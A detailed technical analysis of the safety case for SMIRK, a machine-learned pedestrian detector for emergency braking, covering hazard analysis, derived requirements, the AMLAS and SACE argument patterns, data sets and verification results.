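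SMIRK has one system safety requirement, which is to start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. If the car can no longer avoid the collision, braking should still reduce the speed of the impact. Borg and colleagues held a workshop with all the project's partners to analyse the hazards. They found two, one for each half of the rule:

| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
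|---|---|---|
| Half of the rule that fails | "If": the car should brake but does not | "Only if": the car brakes but should not |
| Severity | Very high, with a high risk of death | High, and possibly fatal |
| Controllability | High, because the driver can brake | Very low, because the driver cannot counteract the braking |
| Requirement on the learned component | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives a time to collision under four seconds | Reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data |

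Controllability is how easily the people involved can still prevent harm. ISO 26262 combines it with severity and exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) to determine how strict a safety level to assign. The published analysis gives no exposure rating, so a reader cannot work out the level for either hazard.

The ratings also depend on circumstances outside the learned component. A missed pedestrian is controllable only because SMIRK assists a human driver. In a driverless shuttle, nobody could step in, so the same detector would need much stricter limits. Even a human driver may come to rely on the system and react late. Ghost braking is dangerous mainly because another car may be following closely, but SMIRK's ODD has no other traffic. The severity rating for ghost braking therefore fits ordinary roads better than the road in the safety case.

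The requirement to reject unfamiliar input covers only part of the hazard it addresses. A detector might mistake a familiar-looking object for a pedestrian, and a check for unfamiliar images would not catch the mistake. A separate limit on false positives partly covers such cases.

### Ten measurable requirements

Borg and colleagues then turned the two requirements into ten that they could test. The six performance requirements apply to pedestrians on or near the road when the time to collision is under four seconds:

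| Property | Requirement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy | 80 m |
| Missed detections | Miss at most 7% | 50 m |
| False positives | At most 0.1% per image | 80 m |
| Repeated misses | In 99% of sequences of five images, miss a pedestrian at most once | 80 m |
| Position | Locate pedestrians to within 50 cm | 80 m |
| Speed | Process at least ten images per second | – |

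The four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres. The detector must perform as required in every situation within the ODD, and must identify pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size or appearance.

Few of these numbers come from an analysis of SMIRK's own risks. Hawkins and colleagues give the 93% as an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, without deriving it. Borg and colleagues checked it in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. A feasibility analysis shows that a network can reach 93%, but not whether 93% is enough to protect pedestrians.

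A borrowed limit can also mean something different in a new system. SMIRK's limits on repeated misses and position error come from Gauerhof and colleagues, who considered a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in a town. They allowed one miss in five images because a later component ignores changes that last for a single image. Their camera takes 30 images a second, so five images span a sixth of a second. SMIRK's requirement uses ten images a second, so five images span half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost ten metres. SMIRK's written requirement also applies to 99% of sequences, while the published tests use a pass mark of 97%.

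In the earlier work, Gauerhof and colleagues require detection at 50 metres because they say a car travelling at 60 km/h and slowing by 20 km/h each second needs that distance to stop. The car would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, which is 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The mistake is on the safe side, but it shows why a safety case should include the calculation as well as the result.

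Borg and colleagues also took the four-second threshold from an earlier research system, but they checked it against braking distances at different speeds, a check that others can easily repeat.

### Twenty-seven chances to see a pedestrian

At 70 km/h a car covers 19.4 metres per second. If the pedestrian is standing still, a time to collision of four seconds corresponds to a distance of

$$19.4 \times 4 \approx 78 \text{ m}$$

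which explains why most of the performance requirements reach to 80 metres. They don't quite cover every case in the ODD. A pedestrian running towards the car at nearly 15 km/h is about 94 metres away when the time to collision falls below four seconds, so the requirements start to apply roughly half a second later.

With an assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs

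$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.4^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ m}$$

to stop. It therefore has about 51 metres in which to notice a stationary pedestrian, and covers them in 2.6 seconds. At ten images per second, the detector gets about 27 chances, counting the image at the start. Any delay before the brakes take full effect would reduce this number.

With the four-second threshold, the car stops some 50 metres short of the pedestrian if the detector recognises them in the first image. This leaves plenty of room for missed detections, but the car may also brake at full power for someone the driver has already seen and planned to slow down for.

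Now suppose the detector misses 7% of images and each miss is independent of the others. The probability of missing all 27 is

$$0.07^{27} \approx 7 \times 10^{-32}$$

or nearly $10^{-31}$. If every person on Earth met a SMIRK car once a second, the first complete miss would be expected after about 50 trillion years.

This number isn't credible, because misses in successive images are correlated, as the first section explained. If the network has never learned to recognise the pedestrian's coat, it may miss the pedestrian in all 27 images. SMIRK's ODD strengthens the correlation, since the light is constant and the pedestrian never changes direction. SMIRK's design strengthens it further, because once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, the system ignores that object in all later images.

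The same 7% is compatible with very different risks:

| How the misses are distributed | Probability of missing a pedestrian in all 27 images |
|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | About $10^{-31}$ |
| 1% of pedestrians always missed, the others in about 6% of images | 1 in 100 |
| 7% of pedestrians always missed, the others never | 7 in 100 |

SMIRK's limit on repeated misses helps here because it is the only one of the ten requirements that covers successive images. It would rule out all three detectors in the table. Even if misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would produce two or more misses in about 4% of five-image sequences, and the requirement allows 1%. But a detector that missed one pedestrian in 200 every time, and never missed anyone else, would pass because it would miss only 0.5% of images and fail in only 0.5% of sequences. The car would still hit one pedestrian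 in 200 unless the driver braked.

### A requirement for the whole encounter

The car must detect a pedestrian at least once while it can still stop. A requirement for this has to define when an encounter starts and when it is too late to brake. For SMIRK, the encounter could start when the time to collision falls below four seconds and end at the last moment when full braking still prevents the collision. The requirement also has to specify how many detections the system needs before it acts, and limit the probability that an encounter passes with fewer.

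That limit can come from the acceptable risk. If $r$ is the tolerable rate of collisions due to missed pedestrians, $e$ is the rate at which collisions become imminent, and $h$ is the share of those in which the driver brakes in time, then the probability $p$ of missing a whole encounter must satisfy

$$p \le \frac{r}{e\,(1-h)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that society tolerates one such collision in ten million hours, a collision becomes imminent once in 10,000 hours, and the driver prevents nine out of ten. The system may then miss at most one encounter in 100, or one in 1,000 if there is no driver. This limit should also hold separately for each group of people, such as children.

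Tests then have to count encounters instead of images, and a thousand images of one person crossing a road count as one encounter. By the method used for the factory vehicles in the previous section, supporting a limit of one complete miss in 1,000 encounters takes about 9,200 independent encounters with no complete miss.

Hawkins begins his stop-sign example with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. He divides this by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The designers then decide how many detections the car needs before it responds, and from how far away. This leads to a per-image requirement that the component correctly detect the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres. Hawkins omits the intermediate figures, so a reader cannot check how 95% follows from the permissible number of misses.

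He also requires the component to report a non-existent stop sign in no more than 1% of images. At ten images per second, a component at that limit would report a non-existent sign every ten seconds on average. The requirement makes sense only if a later component ignores isolated detections, which the safety case must also establish.

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) start from a limit of one failure in 100 million hours for a car that must stay in its lane on a motorway. They calculate that the car's estimate of its position may be too inaccurate for at most 143 images in a row, and they allow a probability of $6 \times 10^{-10}$ that errors last longer. If errors were independent, the network could be wrong in 86% of images and still meet this limit. The team instead assumed that errors tend to persist,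 which they modelled with a growth factor of 1.05, so the network may be wrong in only 2.7% of images.

The difference between 86% and 2.7% comes entirely from the assumption about correlation, so the growth factor needs its own evidence. Shahbeigi and colleagues then set the required accuracy at 88.9%, which allows errors in 11.1% of images, four times the limit they had derived. They justify the lower accuracy by citing validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the car. They recognise that no such model covers an error that occurs every time a certain input appears. Developers have to find and remove those errors before release.

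### Does meeting the requirements control the hazard?

All these derivations rest on the premise that if the component meets its requirements, the hazard is under control. In AMLAS the premise appears in two places. Condensed, and with the goals renamed, the structure looks like this:

- M1, goal: The learned component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it.
  - in context of MA1, assumption: The allocated safety requirements are correct.
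  - supported by MS1, strategy: Translate the allocated requirements into measurable ones
    - supported by M2, goal: The measurable requirements are a valid translation.
      - supported by MSn1, solution: Results of reviews and simulations
    - supported by M3, goal: The trained network satisfies the measurable requirements.

Test results for the network support only M3. Assumption MA1 needs an argument in the safety case for the whole vehicle. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) likewise starts from the system's safety requirements.

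For M2, SMIRK's developers relied on a formal inspection of the requirements. Each reviewer read the document alone, from an assigned point of view, and two weeks later the group discussed their findings. The inspection led to two new requirements, one that the detector must recognise pedestrians of any size and one that it must recognise pedestrians of any appearance. It was worthwhile, but it could find only the omissions that a reviewer thought of.

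Simulation would be a harder test of M2. The AMLAS guidance suggests building a simulated system that meets the requirements and observing how it behaves. For SMIRK, engineers could replace the network with an artificial detector that makes as many errors as the requirements allow and concentrates them on a few pedestrians. If the simulated car hits those pedestrians, the requirements are too weak, no matter how well the real network meets them.

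Even perfect detection does not guarantee safety. In two of SMIRK's simulated tests, the car braked at the first opportunity and still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 or 20 metres away. The detector met its requirements in both tests, but the assumption that the rest of the system would have enough time was false. The safety case therefore needs a claim about how close a pedestrian can be when the radar first reports a collision course.

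A learned component can contribute to a hazard even when its output is accurate. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a car that correctly finds lane markings but follows old ones that road workers have replaced, and an uncrewed aircraft that learned to avoid collisions by banking left. When another aircraft suddenly approaches head-on, the rules of the air require both to turn right. If the uncrewed aircraft banks left while the other turns right, they may collide, even though banking left was the best manoeuvre by the measure used in training. A limit on the error rate would not catch either problem, because neither component made an error by its own measure.

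Error rates also count all errors equally, even though some are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign. SMIRK's requirements reduce this problem by counting only objects on a collision course. But a miss at 78 metres, with 26 chances left to detect the object, still counts as much towards the 93% as a miss at the last moment when the car can still stop.

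### What counts as a pedestrian

The most basic difficulty, described in the first section, is that "pedestrian" has no exact specification. People would brake for a man lying in the road or a woman in a wheelchair without asking whether the word applies. The AMLAS guidance calls the difference between such implicit intentions and the explicit requirements a "semantic gap". Smith and colleagues note that this gap is often the reason for using machine learning, since engineers who could write the specification might not need a network.

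SMIRK's developers closed the gap by narrowing the meaning of "pedestrian". Their requirements cover only upright people, which excludes anyone sitting or lying on the road. The simulator has only eight pedestrian figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male road worker, so a detector that recognises all eight perfectly could still fail to recognise a girl in a raincoat.

Some requirements depend on people's intentions, which a camera cannot measure. For example, a car should stop at a crossing for people who are about to cross. Gauerhof and colleagues use distance instead, and count anyone within one metre of the crossing as about to cross, and no one else. The car may therefore stop for a person who is walking away. It may also fail to stop for a child who is three metres from the crossing and running towards it. She could be on the road in a second, while a car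 50 metres away at 60 km/h needs three seconds to arrive.

Writing requirements down still helps, because reviewers can compare them with the world and with the data. Gauerhof and colleagues required their images to include the types of pedestrian who use British crossings. When they checked a public data set against this requirement, they found omissions that a high score on the data set would not have revealed. The images included children and a man pushing a buggy, but no people with disabilities, nobody carrying an umbrella, and too little variety of skin colour and ethnicity. Most of the people were also much closer than the 50 metres at which the car has to decide whether to stop.

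## The argument that covers training data, model and deployment

Once a detector has measurable requirements, its developers have to show that it meets them. They need reasons to trust the training images, the training process, the tests, and the computer the detector runs on. AMLAS, the method used for SMIRK's safety case, has GSN templates for all of these. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it goes into service.

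### From one pattern to six stages

AMLAS grew out of argument patterns that Picardi, Paterson and colleagues published in 2020 in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. In their main pattern, the top claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context, and test results support this claim directly. Relying on these results also means relying on the requirements, the data, the model and the description of the environment. The pattern therefore marks each of these with an assurance claim point, a black square on a GSN diagram which shows that a separate argument must justify confidence in the item.

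Picardi and colleagues used one general template for these confidence arguments: list the qualities the item should have, then show which activities secured each of them. AMLAS has more specific patterns for six stages of development and names the documents that belong to each stage. The 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues has 34 documents, all of which appear in SMIRK's safety case. The journal version by Paterson and colleagues has 36, because it reworks the deployment stage:

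| Stage | Top claim | Supporting claims | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in its defined environment | The requirements hold in development and in deployment | 7, including descriptions of the system, environment and component |
| 2. Requirements | The developed model satisfies the allocated requirements | The measurable requirements are a valid translation, and the model meets them | 4, including the measurable requirements and their validation results |
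| 3. Data | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient | The data requirements are sufficient, and the data meet them | 9, including three data sets and a log of how the team generated them |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | The model passes internal tests, and its type, parameters and development process are appropriate | 5, including the model and its development log |
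| 5. Verification | The model satisfies each measurable requirement | Verification is independent of development, and tests, proofs or both show that the requirement holds | 4, including the verification results |
| 6. Deployment | The deployed component satisfies the allocated requirements | Changes of hardware or software do no harm, integration tests pass, and a process manages violated assumptions throughout the system's life | 7, including a log of deployment assumptions |

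The 36 documents include the six blank patterns, the six completed arguments, the trained model and the three data sets. The other 20 are descriptions, requirements, logs and reports.

Verification results sit directly below the requirement they support, while the data and learning arguments attach beside it at assurance claim points. A good data set is therefore a reason to expect the detector to perform on the road as it did in tests, rather than evidence that it finds pedestrians.

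In the scoping stage, engineers state what the component must achieve without mentioning machine learning. In the requirements stage, they translate this into something they can measure on a network, which can lose information. For the stop-sign detector from the previous section, Paterson and colleagues translate the limits on missed signs, false detections and position error into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. A detector could make up for extra misses with fewer false alarms and still reach 0.90. As Paterson and colleagues acknowledge, the safety case must therefore show that a detector with this score also meets the three original limits.

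### The data argument

 With nine documents, the data stage is the largest of the six. Condensed, and with the goals renamed, its argument looks like this:

- D1, goal: The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
  - in context of DC1, context: Development data, internal test data and verification data
  - supported by DS1, strategy: Argument over the data requirements
    - supported by D2, goal: The data requirements make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the safety requirements.
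      - supported by DSn1, solution: Data requirements justification report
    - supported by D3, goal: The data satisfy the data requirements.
      - in context of DC2, context: Data generation log
      - supported by DS2, strategy: Argument over each type of data requirement
        - supported by D4 to D7, goals: The data meet the requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.
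          - supported by DSn2 to DSn5, solutions: Validation results for each quality

Hawkins and colleagues point out that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, so D2 is only the claim that developers could build one from data of this kind.

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK and sorted them under the four qualities. Data are relevant if they match the system and its operating environment. For example, each SMIRK image must show the view from a camera position representative of the one on the car.

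It is easy to define relevance too narrowly. In the stop-sign example, the car will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany. Paterson and colleagues require that the images resemble those from the car's camera and show only signs found on British roads, so the team has to remove images of other signs. The remaining images would still show traffic driving on the right. The data could meet both written requirements (D3) even though the requirements were inadequate (D2).

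Data are complete if they cover the range of conditions in which the component must work. SMIRK's images must include crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. The developers wrote scripts that started pedestrians at ten distances, 10 metres apart, and combined these with four speeds and seven crossing angles. Adding scenarios with pedestrians walking along the road brought the total to 616 for each of the simulator's eight figures.

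Balance concerns how many examples the data contain of each class or important feature. SMIRK's data must represent ages fairly. One of the eight figures is a boy, so children make up 12.5% of the pedestrian data. Borg and colleagues compared this with Swedish statistics, in which people under 20 account for 12% of pedestrian deaths but 27% of pedestrian accidents. The data look balanced if the standard is deaths, but appear to have too few children if it is accidents. Neither comparison shows how many images of children the network needs, and a group that is harder to detect may need more than its share of images.

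Accurate data have correct labels and measurements. In SMIRK, the box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The simulator identifies which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so a script can draw the boxes. People usually have to label real photographs, and they need rules for cases such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van. The labelling method can greatly affect a model's errors. In a medical study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, errors fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled their labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

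SMIRK's data are weakest on things that are not pedestrians. The simulator contains only what someone has scripted. Only about 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and the only other object in the images is a cylinder. Real roads have bins, dogs, posters and shadows, and Borg and colleagues regard specifying such negative examples for simulated data as an open problem.

### Why developers must not see the verification data

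AMLAS requires three separate data sets. Developers train and adjust the model on the development data, then compare candidate models on the internal test data. A separate team tests the chosen model on the verification data, which the developers never see.

Developers who know which images a model fails on can adjust it until it passes those images, without curing the general weakness. They can also mislead themselves by accident. Suppose they train 100 networks that each really miss 8% of pedestrians, when the limit is 7%. On 1,000 independent test images, the standard deviation of each network's score is

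$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000}} \approx 0.009$$

or about 0.9 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 100 will miss only about 6% and appear to pass. Networks tested on the same images tend to share errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. On fresh verification data, the chosen network's expected miss rate is 8% again.

This protection weakens with use, because developers who try again after a model fails verification have already learned something about the data from the result. A team that verifies repeatedly therefore needs fresh images.

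Hawkins and colleagues ask for more independence between development and verification when the model is more critical, up to separate teams or organisations. For SMIRK, engineers from the company Infotiv led the verification, and another company, Semcon, led the development of the model. But all three data sets came from the same simulator. If the simulator renders people unrealistically, the verification images will have the same flaw regardless of who runs the tests.

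SMIRK's developers also divided the pedestrian figures between the sets:

| Data set | Pedestrian figures |
|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual clothes, man in business clothes |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male road worker |

This lets verification test whether the network recognises people it has never seen. But it conflicts with another SMIRK data requirement, that the images include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The three sets together meet this requirement, but the development data contain no children or road workers.

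The conflict comes partly from the AMLAS pattern, whose top claim covers all three data sets. Yet Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, and they want it to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. A safety case should therefore have separate requirements for each data set, and it should not treat the miss rate on deliberately difficult images as the rate to expect in service.

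### Learning, verification and deployment

The learning argument rests on internal test results and on claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate. The development log, in which the developers record their decisions and reasons, is the evidence for all three claims.

SMIRK's log is short. The team chose YOLOv5s, a small off-the-shelf detector, for its balance of speed and accuracy in its maker's published experiments, and checked that it was feasible for SMIRK. They kept its default training settings and trained it for ten passes through the data. They then set the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian at 0.448 to keep false positives within their limit. These are ordinary choices, but the log contains little evidence to rule out that other settings would have missed fewer people. An argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable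 would need a record of the search for such settings.

In the verification stage, every measurable requirement needs at least one test or proof. For a test, the safety case must show that the results are good, that the test data suit the intent of the requirement, and that the test platform resembles the one the system will run on. For a proof, it must show that the mathematical property captures the requirement and that the formal model represents the real network and its environment.

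The deployment stage covers the differences between the model the engineers tested and the component installed in the vehicle. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's weights less precisely. This can change the network's outputs, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

The 2021 version of this stage also includes a log of erroneous behaviour, in which developers predict the component's mistakes so that the rest of the system can tolerate them. For example, people do not suddenly disappear, so the system can ignore a brief gap in detecting someone. The journal version replaces this log with a log of deployment assumptions. Developers of collision-avoidance systems have good reason to keep both logs, because whether a missed detection leads to a collision depends on how the rest of the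 system responds.

### Testing the argument

Put as premises, the whole argument runs as follows:

1. The safety requirements allocated to the component are correct.
2. The measurable requirements preserve their intent.
3. The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model.
4. The developers chose and trained the model appropriately.
5. Independent verification shows that the model meets each measurable requirement.
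6. The component still meets its requirements once it is in the vehicle, and a process manages any assumption that fails in service.

If all six premises hold, the component satisfies its safety requirements in its defined environment. In AMLAS, the first is an assumption and the other five need evidence.

Premises 3 and 4 are largely about process, and a good process does not guarantee a good product. A careful team with perfect records can still train a network that misses people in red coats. AMLAS allows for this by requiring verification of the finished model as well. Process evidence then affects how much a pass is worth. Suppose that a share $g$ of a team's networks really meet the requirement, and that good networks pass verification with probability $a$ and bad ones with probability $b$. The probability that a network is bad even though it passed is

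$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-g)\,b}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b}$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.1$, this probability is 9.5% for a team that produces good networks half the time, and 1.2% for one that does so nine times out of ten. If the verification data leak to the better team and $b$ rises to 0.8, its probability rises to 8.6%, so the leak cancels most of the benefit of its careful process.

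These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain for an actual safety case. Paterson and colleagues are evaluating AMLAS in further case studies, but they expect qualitative insights, which would not show how much the method raises $g$.

Premise 3 depends on completeness, which is hard to show for an open road. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector for 43 types of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are

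$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$$

combinations. A systematic check might find, for instance, no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are not a problem.

This deals with gaps in the list of combinations, but not with conditions that nobody listed. The 16,856 combinations include no sign with a sticker and no picture of a sign on the back of a bus, and counting images would not reveal the omission. AMLAS includes two other ways to find such conditions. The verification team looks for realistic ways to make the model fail, which depends on the team's imagination, and monitoring can detect unfamiliar conditions once the system is in service. The completeness claim is easier to defend if it refers explicitly to the listed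 conditions and a separate argument supports the list. SMIRK's developers could cover nearly everything only because their simulated world contains so little.

Someone also has to decide whether a completed pattern is good enough. It is easy to fill the blanks with the name of a model or a report, but harder to justify the words "sufficient", "appropriate" and "representative", which are already in the template. AMLAS sets no general thresholds for these words. It requires written justifications, which a reviewer can accept or reject.

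SMIRK's learning argument omits the template's separate claim about the development process. The project's partners inspected the data requirements, and academic peer reviewers examined the safety case, but none of them had to decide whether to allow a car onto the road. Because the industrial partners were wary of liability, the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. An assessor of a real vehicle would need that record to check that the verification team was independent.

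One of the open questions Paterson and colleagues list is how to justify the four data qualities from a safety perspective. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also find that gaps remain before assurance for AI-based autonomous systems can match assurance for conventional safety-critical systems.

### How the component's argument joins the system's

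AMLAS covers only the learned component, while its companion SACE, the guidance for whole autonomous systems by Hawkins and colleagues, covers the levels above. The SACE argument is that, inside the ODD, the system follows a safe operating concept, which specifies how it must behave to control the identified hazards. For every safety requirement at each level of the design, engineers provide evidence directly, pass the requirement down to the next level, or do both.

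For a driverless shuttle, the requirement to stop for pedestrians might become a requirement on the perception system to report them in time, and then one on the camera's detector to recognise them. The top claim of the AMLAS argument covers this last requirement. In GSN, the shuttle's safety case can refer to that claim as an away goal.

The pattern also has a goal at each level for failures that the design introduces. SMIRK, for example, relies on the radar to determine when the detector examines an image. An argument about the level above the detector should reveal this weakness, which an argument about the detector alone would miss.

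Using SACE and AMLAS together can leave a gap between subsystem and component requirements. SACE covers the requirements for subsystems but leaves those for individual components to other guidance, while AMLAS takes the component's allocated requirements as given. A team could use both methods and never argue that the detector's requirements follow from those of the perception system. Applying the SACE pattern once more, at component level, would close the gap.

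The descriptions of the environment must also agree. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a domain model for a shuttle in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately, because the word "people" omits differences that affect safety. If the system's engineers write only "people", the detector's developers may collect images of adults and still meet every data requirement they were given.

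SACE covers only work done before the system enters service. AMLAS goes a little further by claiming that a process will manage violated assumptions, but the pattern attaches no evidence to that claim. Paterson and colleagues give an example of what such a process may have to handle. Clinicians using an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer found that it could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified. The team therefore returned to the hazard analysis on which the first stage of the argument depends.

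## Test results as evidence for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK's developers tested the detector alone on stored images, then the whole braking system in simulated encounters, and used the results as evidence that SMIRK meets its measurable requirements. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) found no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical system. Each safety case therefore has to include its own explanation of what its tests show.

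### When a box counts as a detection

A detector draws a rectangle around each pedestrian it finds. Testers compare this predicted box with the true box, which SMIRK's simulator supplies. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of predicted box} + \text{area of true box} - \text{area of overlap}}$$

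Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. SMIRK's testers set the threshold at 0.5, which leads to three outcomes:

- True positive: the predicted box overlaps the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5.
- False positive: the predicted box has a lower IoU, or there is no pedestrian in the image at all.
- Miss, or false negative: there is a pedestrian but no predicted box.

Counting true negatives is not useful, because every empty patch of road would count as one. SMIRK's limit on false positives is therefore a rate per image.

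Suppose a boy is 80 metres away. At that distance SMIRK's camera has about 11 pixels per metre, so he is roughly 15 pixels tall and 5 wide. If the detector draws a box of exactly the right size but two pixels too far to the left, the boxes share 3 × 15 = 45 pixels, and

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{45}{75 + 75 - 45} \approx 0.43$$

The detection of the boy counts as a false positive, even though the box is only 18 centimetres off and SMIRK's position requirement allows an error of up to 50. If the boy is on a collision course, the car should brake.

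Borg and colleagues show two false positives from their tests. One predicted box was much smaller than the true box (IoU 0.3), probably because a single pixel of the person below the visible arm had stretched the true box. The other predicted box was much too large (IoU 0.4). Both images contained a person, and braking would have been right. Borg and colleagues therefore use "false positive" only for the detector's errors and "ghost braking" for the car's.

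The published counts don't quite follow the written definitions. True positives and misses add up to exactly the number of images with a pedestrian, so a badly placed box evidently counts as a miss as well as a false positive. This makes the miss rate slightly too high, which is a conservative error.

### The detector on its own

The verification set has 208,884 images, of which 202,712 show a pedestrian. The detector alone, without the check for unfamiliar images, gave these results:

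| Property | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 151,976 of 158,066 images (96.1%) | Pass |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 165 of 92,592 images (0.18%) | Pass |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 330 in 158,066 images (0.21%) | Fail |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 201 of 152,395 sequences (0.13%) | Pass |
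| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst | Pass |

The 96.1% score understates the detector's performance because it divides the number of pedestrians found by the number of all images within 80 metres, including 5,880 that contain no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The tested detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians present.

Dividing by the total number of test images makes the score depend on how many images are empty, meaning they contain no pedestrian. If one image in ten were empty, a perfect detector would score 90% and fail. The miss rate has the same denominator, so empty images lower it and make the detector look safer than it is. In a test set that was half empty, a detector that missed 14% of pedestrians could have a reported miss rate of 7%. The requirement should instead limit misses as a share of the images that contain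 a pedestrian, so that empty images don't affect the result.

The false positives are a more serious problem than they appear from the 0.21% figure. Besides pedestrians, the verification set contains cubes and pyramids, which stand in for other objects. Borg and colleagues break the results down by man, woman and child. These groups account for 534 of the 990 false positives at all distances, and for all but 1,000 of the images. The other 456 false positives must come from the 1,000 images of cubes and pyramids, so the detector mistook these shapes for a person in about 46% of those images.

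The average false-positive rate obscures this because only one image in 200 shows a shape. If one in ten did, shapes alone would raise the rate to about 4.6% per image, 46 times the limit. The rate was 0.1% on the development data, where cylinders were the only other objects, and 0.42% on the internal test data, which included cones and spheres. A limit on false positives is therefore of little use unless the requirement also specifies which objects the detector will encounter and how often. SMIRK as a whole meets the limit only because its anomaly detector rejects the shapes, but the anomaly detector also causes SMIRK to miss more pedestrians.

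### Where the misses are

Borg and colleagues also report results for slices of the data, such as women, children and running pedestrians. The detector did worst on occluded pedestrians, which here means people partly outside the image because they are entering or leaving it. It found 866 of 1,031, a recall of 0.84. It therefore missed 16%, more than twice the limit for pedestrians within 50 metres.

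This slice has 165 misses, the same number as within 50 metres. They are almost certainly the same images, because only people near the car can touch the edge of the image, which covers a width of about 40 metres at a distance of 50 metres. If so, the detector missed nobody within 50 metres who was fully in view, and the average miss rate of 0.18% combines 0% for people fully in view with 16% for people at the edge of the image.

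Those misses can leave the car too little distance to stop. At 16 m/s and with hard braking of 7 m/s², it needs about 18 metres. When a person enters the image 20 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if the detector misses them in no more than about one image. Borg and colleagues consider weaker detection of occluded people an expected result and record it in their log of erroneous behaviour. The detector would fail their requirement to perform "in all situations" within the ODD if they applied the 7% limit to each slice.

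The slice also doesn't include pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles, the most common kind of occlusion, because the ODD has no other vehicles.

Of the detector's 4,255 misses at all distances, 4,126 were of the boy, nearly all of them beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply. But as the section on hazards showed, SMIRK has to react to a pedestrian running towards a fast car while the pedestrian is still more than 90 metres away. If that pedestrian is a child, the detector is at its weakest when SMIRK first has to react.

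The test on five-image sequences gives a rare measurement of how strongly misses cluster. The detector missed about 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, the expected number of sequences with two or more would be

$$152{,}395 \times \binom{5}{2} \times 0.0014^2 \approx 3$$

The testers found 201, nearly 70 times as many. This is strong evidence against multiplying miss rates across images, even in a simulator with steady light and a clear view.

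### Twenty-five encounters with a pedestrian

The system tests run the detector in a simulated car with its radar and brakes. Borg and colleagues chose 25 of the 2,430 combinations of distance, speed and other classes mentioned earlier. They used pairwise selection, which aims to include every pair of classes, such as "child" with "far away", at least once. The idea is that one or two factors are enough to trigger most failures.

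Twenty-five tests cannot cover all 30 pairs of six appearances and five directions, because each test covers only one pair. One of the missing pairs is a child who moves straight towards the car. Coverage is even lower for combinations of three factors. Appearance, distance and car speed have 54 combinations, so at least 29 went untested. Fourteen of the 25 tests also started below 36 km/h, and only four started above 54 km/h, although the ODD allows speeds up to 70 km/h.

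In all 25 runs, SMIRK sent the braking signal as soon as the radar reported a time to collision under four seconds. The car still hit the pedestrian in the two runs that the section on hazards mentioned:

| Pedestrian's starting distance | Car's initial speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m, running towards the car | 16 m/s | 15.99 m/s |
| 15 m | 11 m/s | 3.11 m/s |

The first collision happened in the only run in which the pedestrian moved straight towards the car.

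Both runs counted as passes because the written criterion was that SMIRK "commences" emergency braking. The system requirement likewise specifies only when braking must start, although braking is also meant to soften an unavoidable impact, which it hardly did in the first run.

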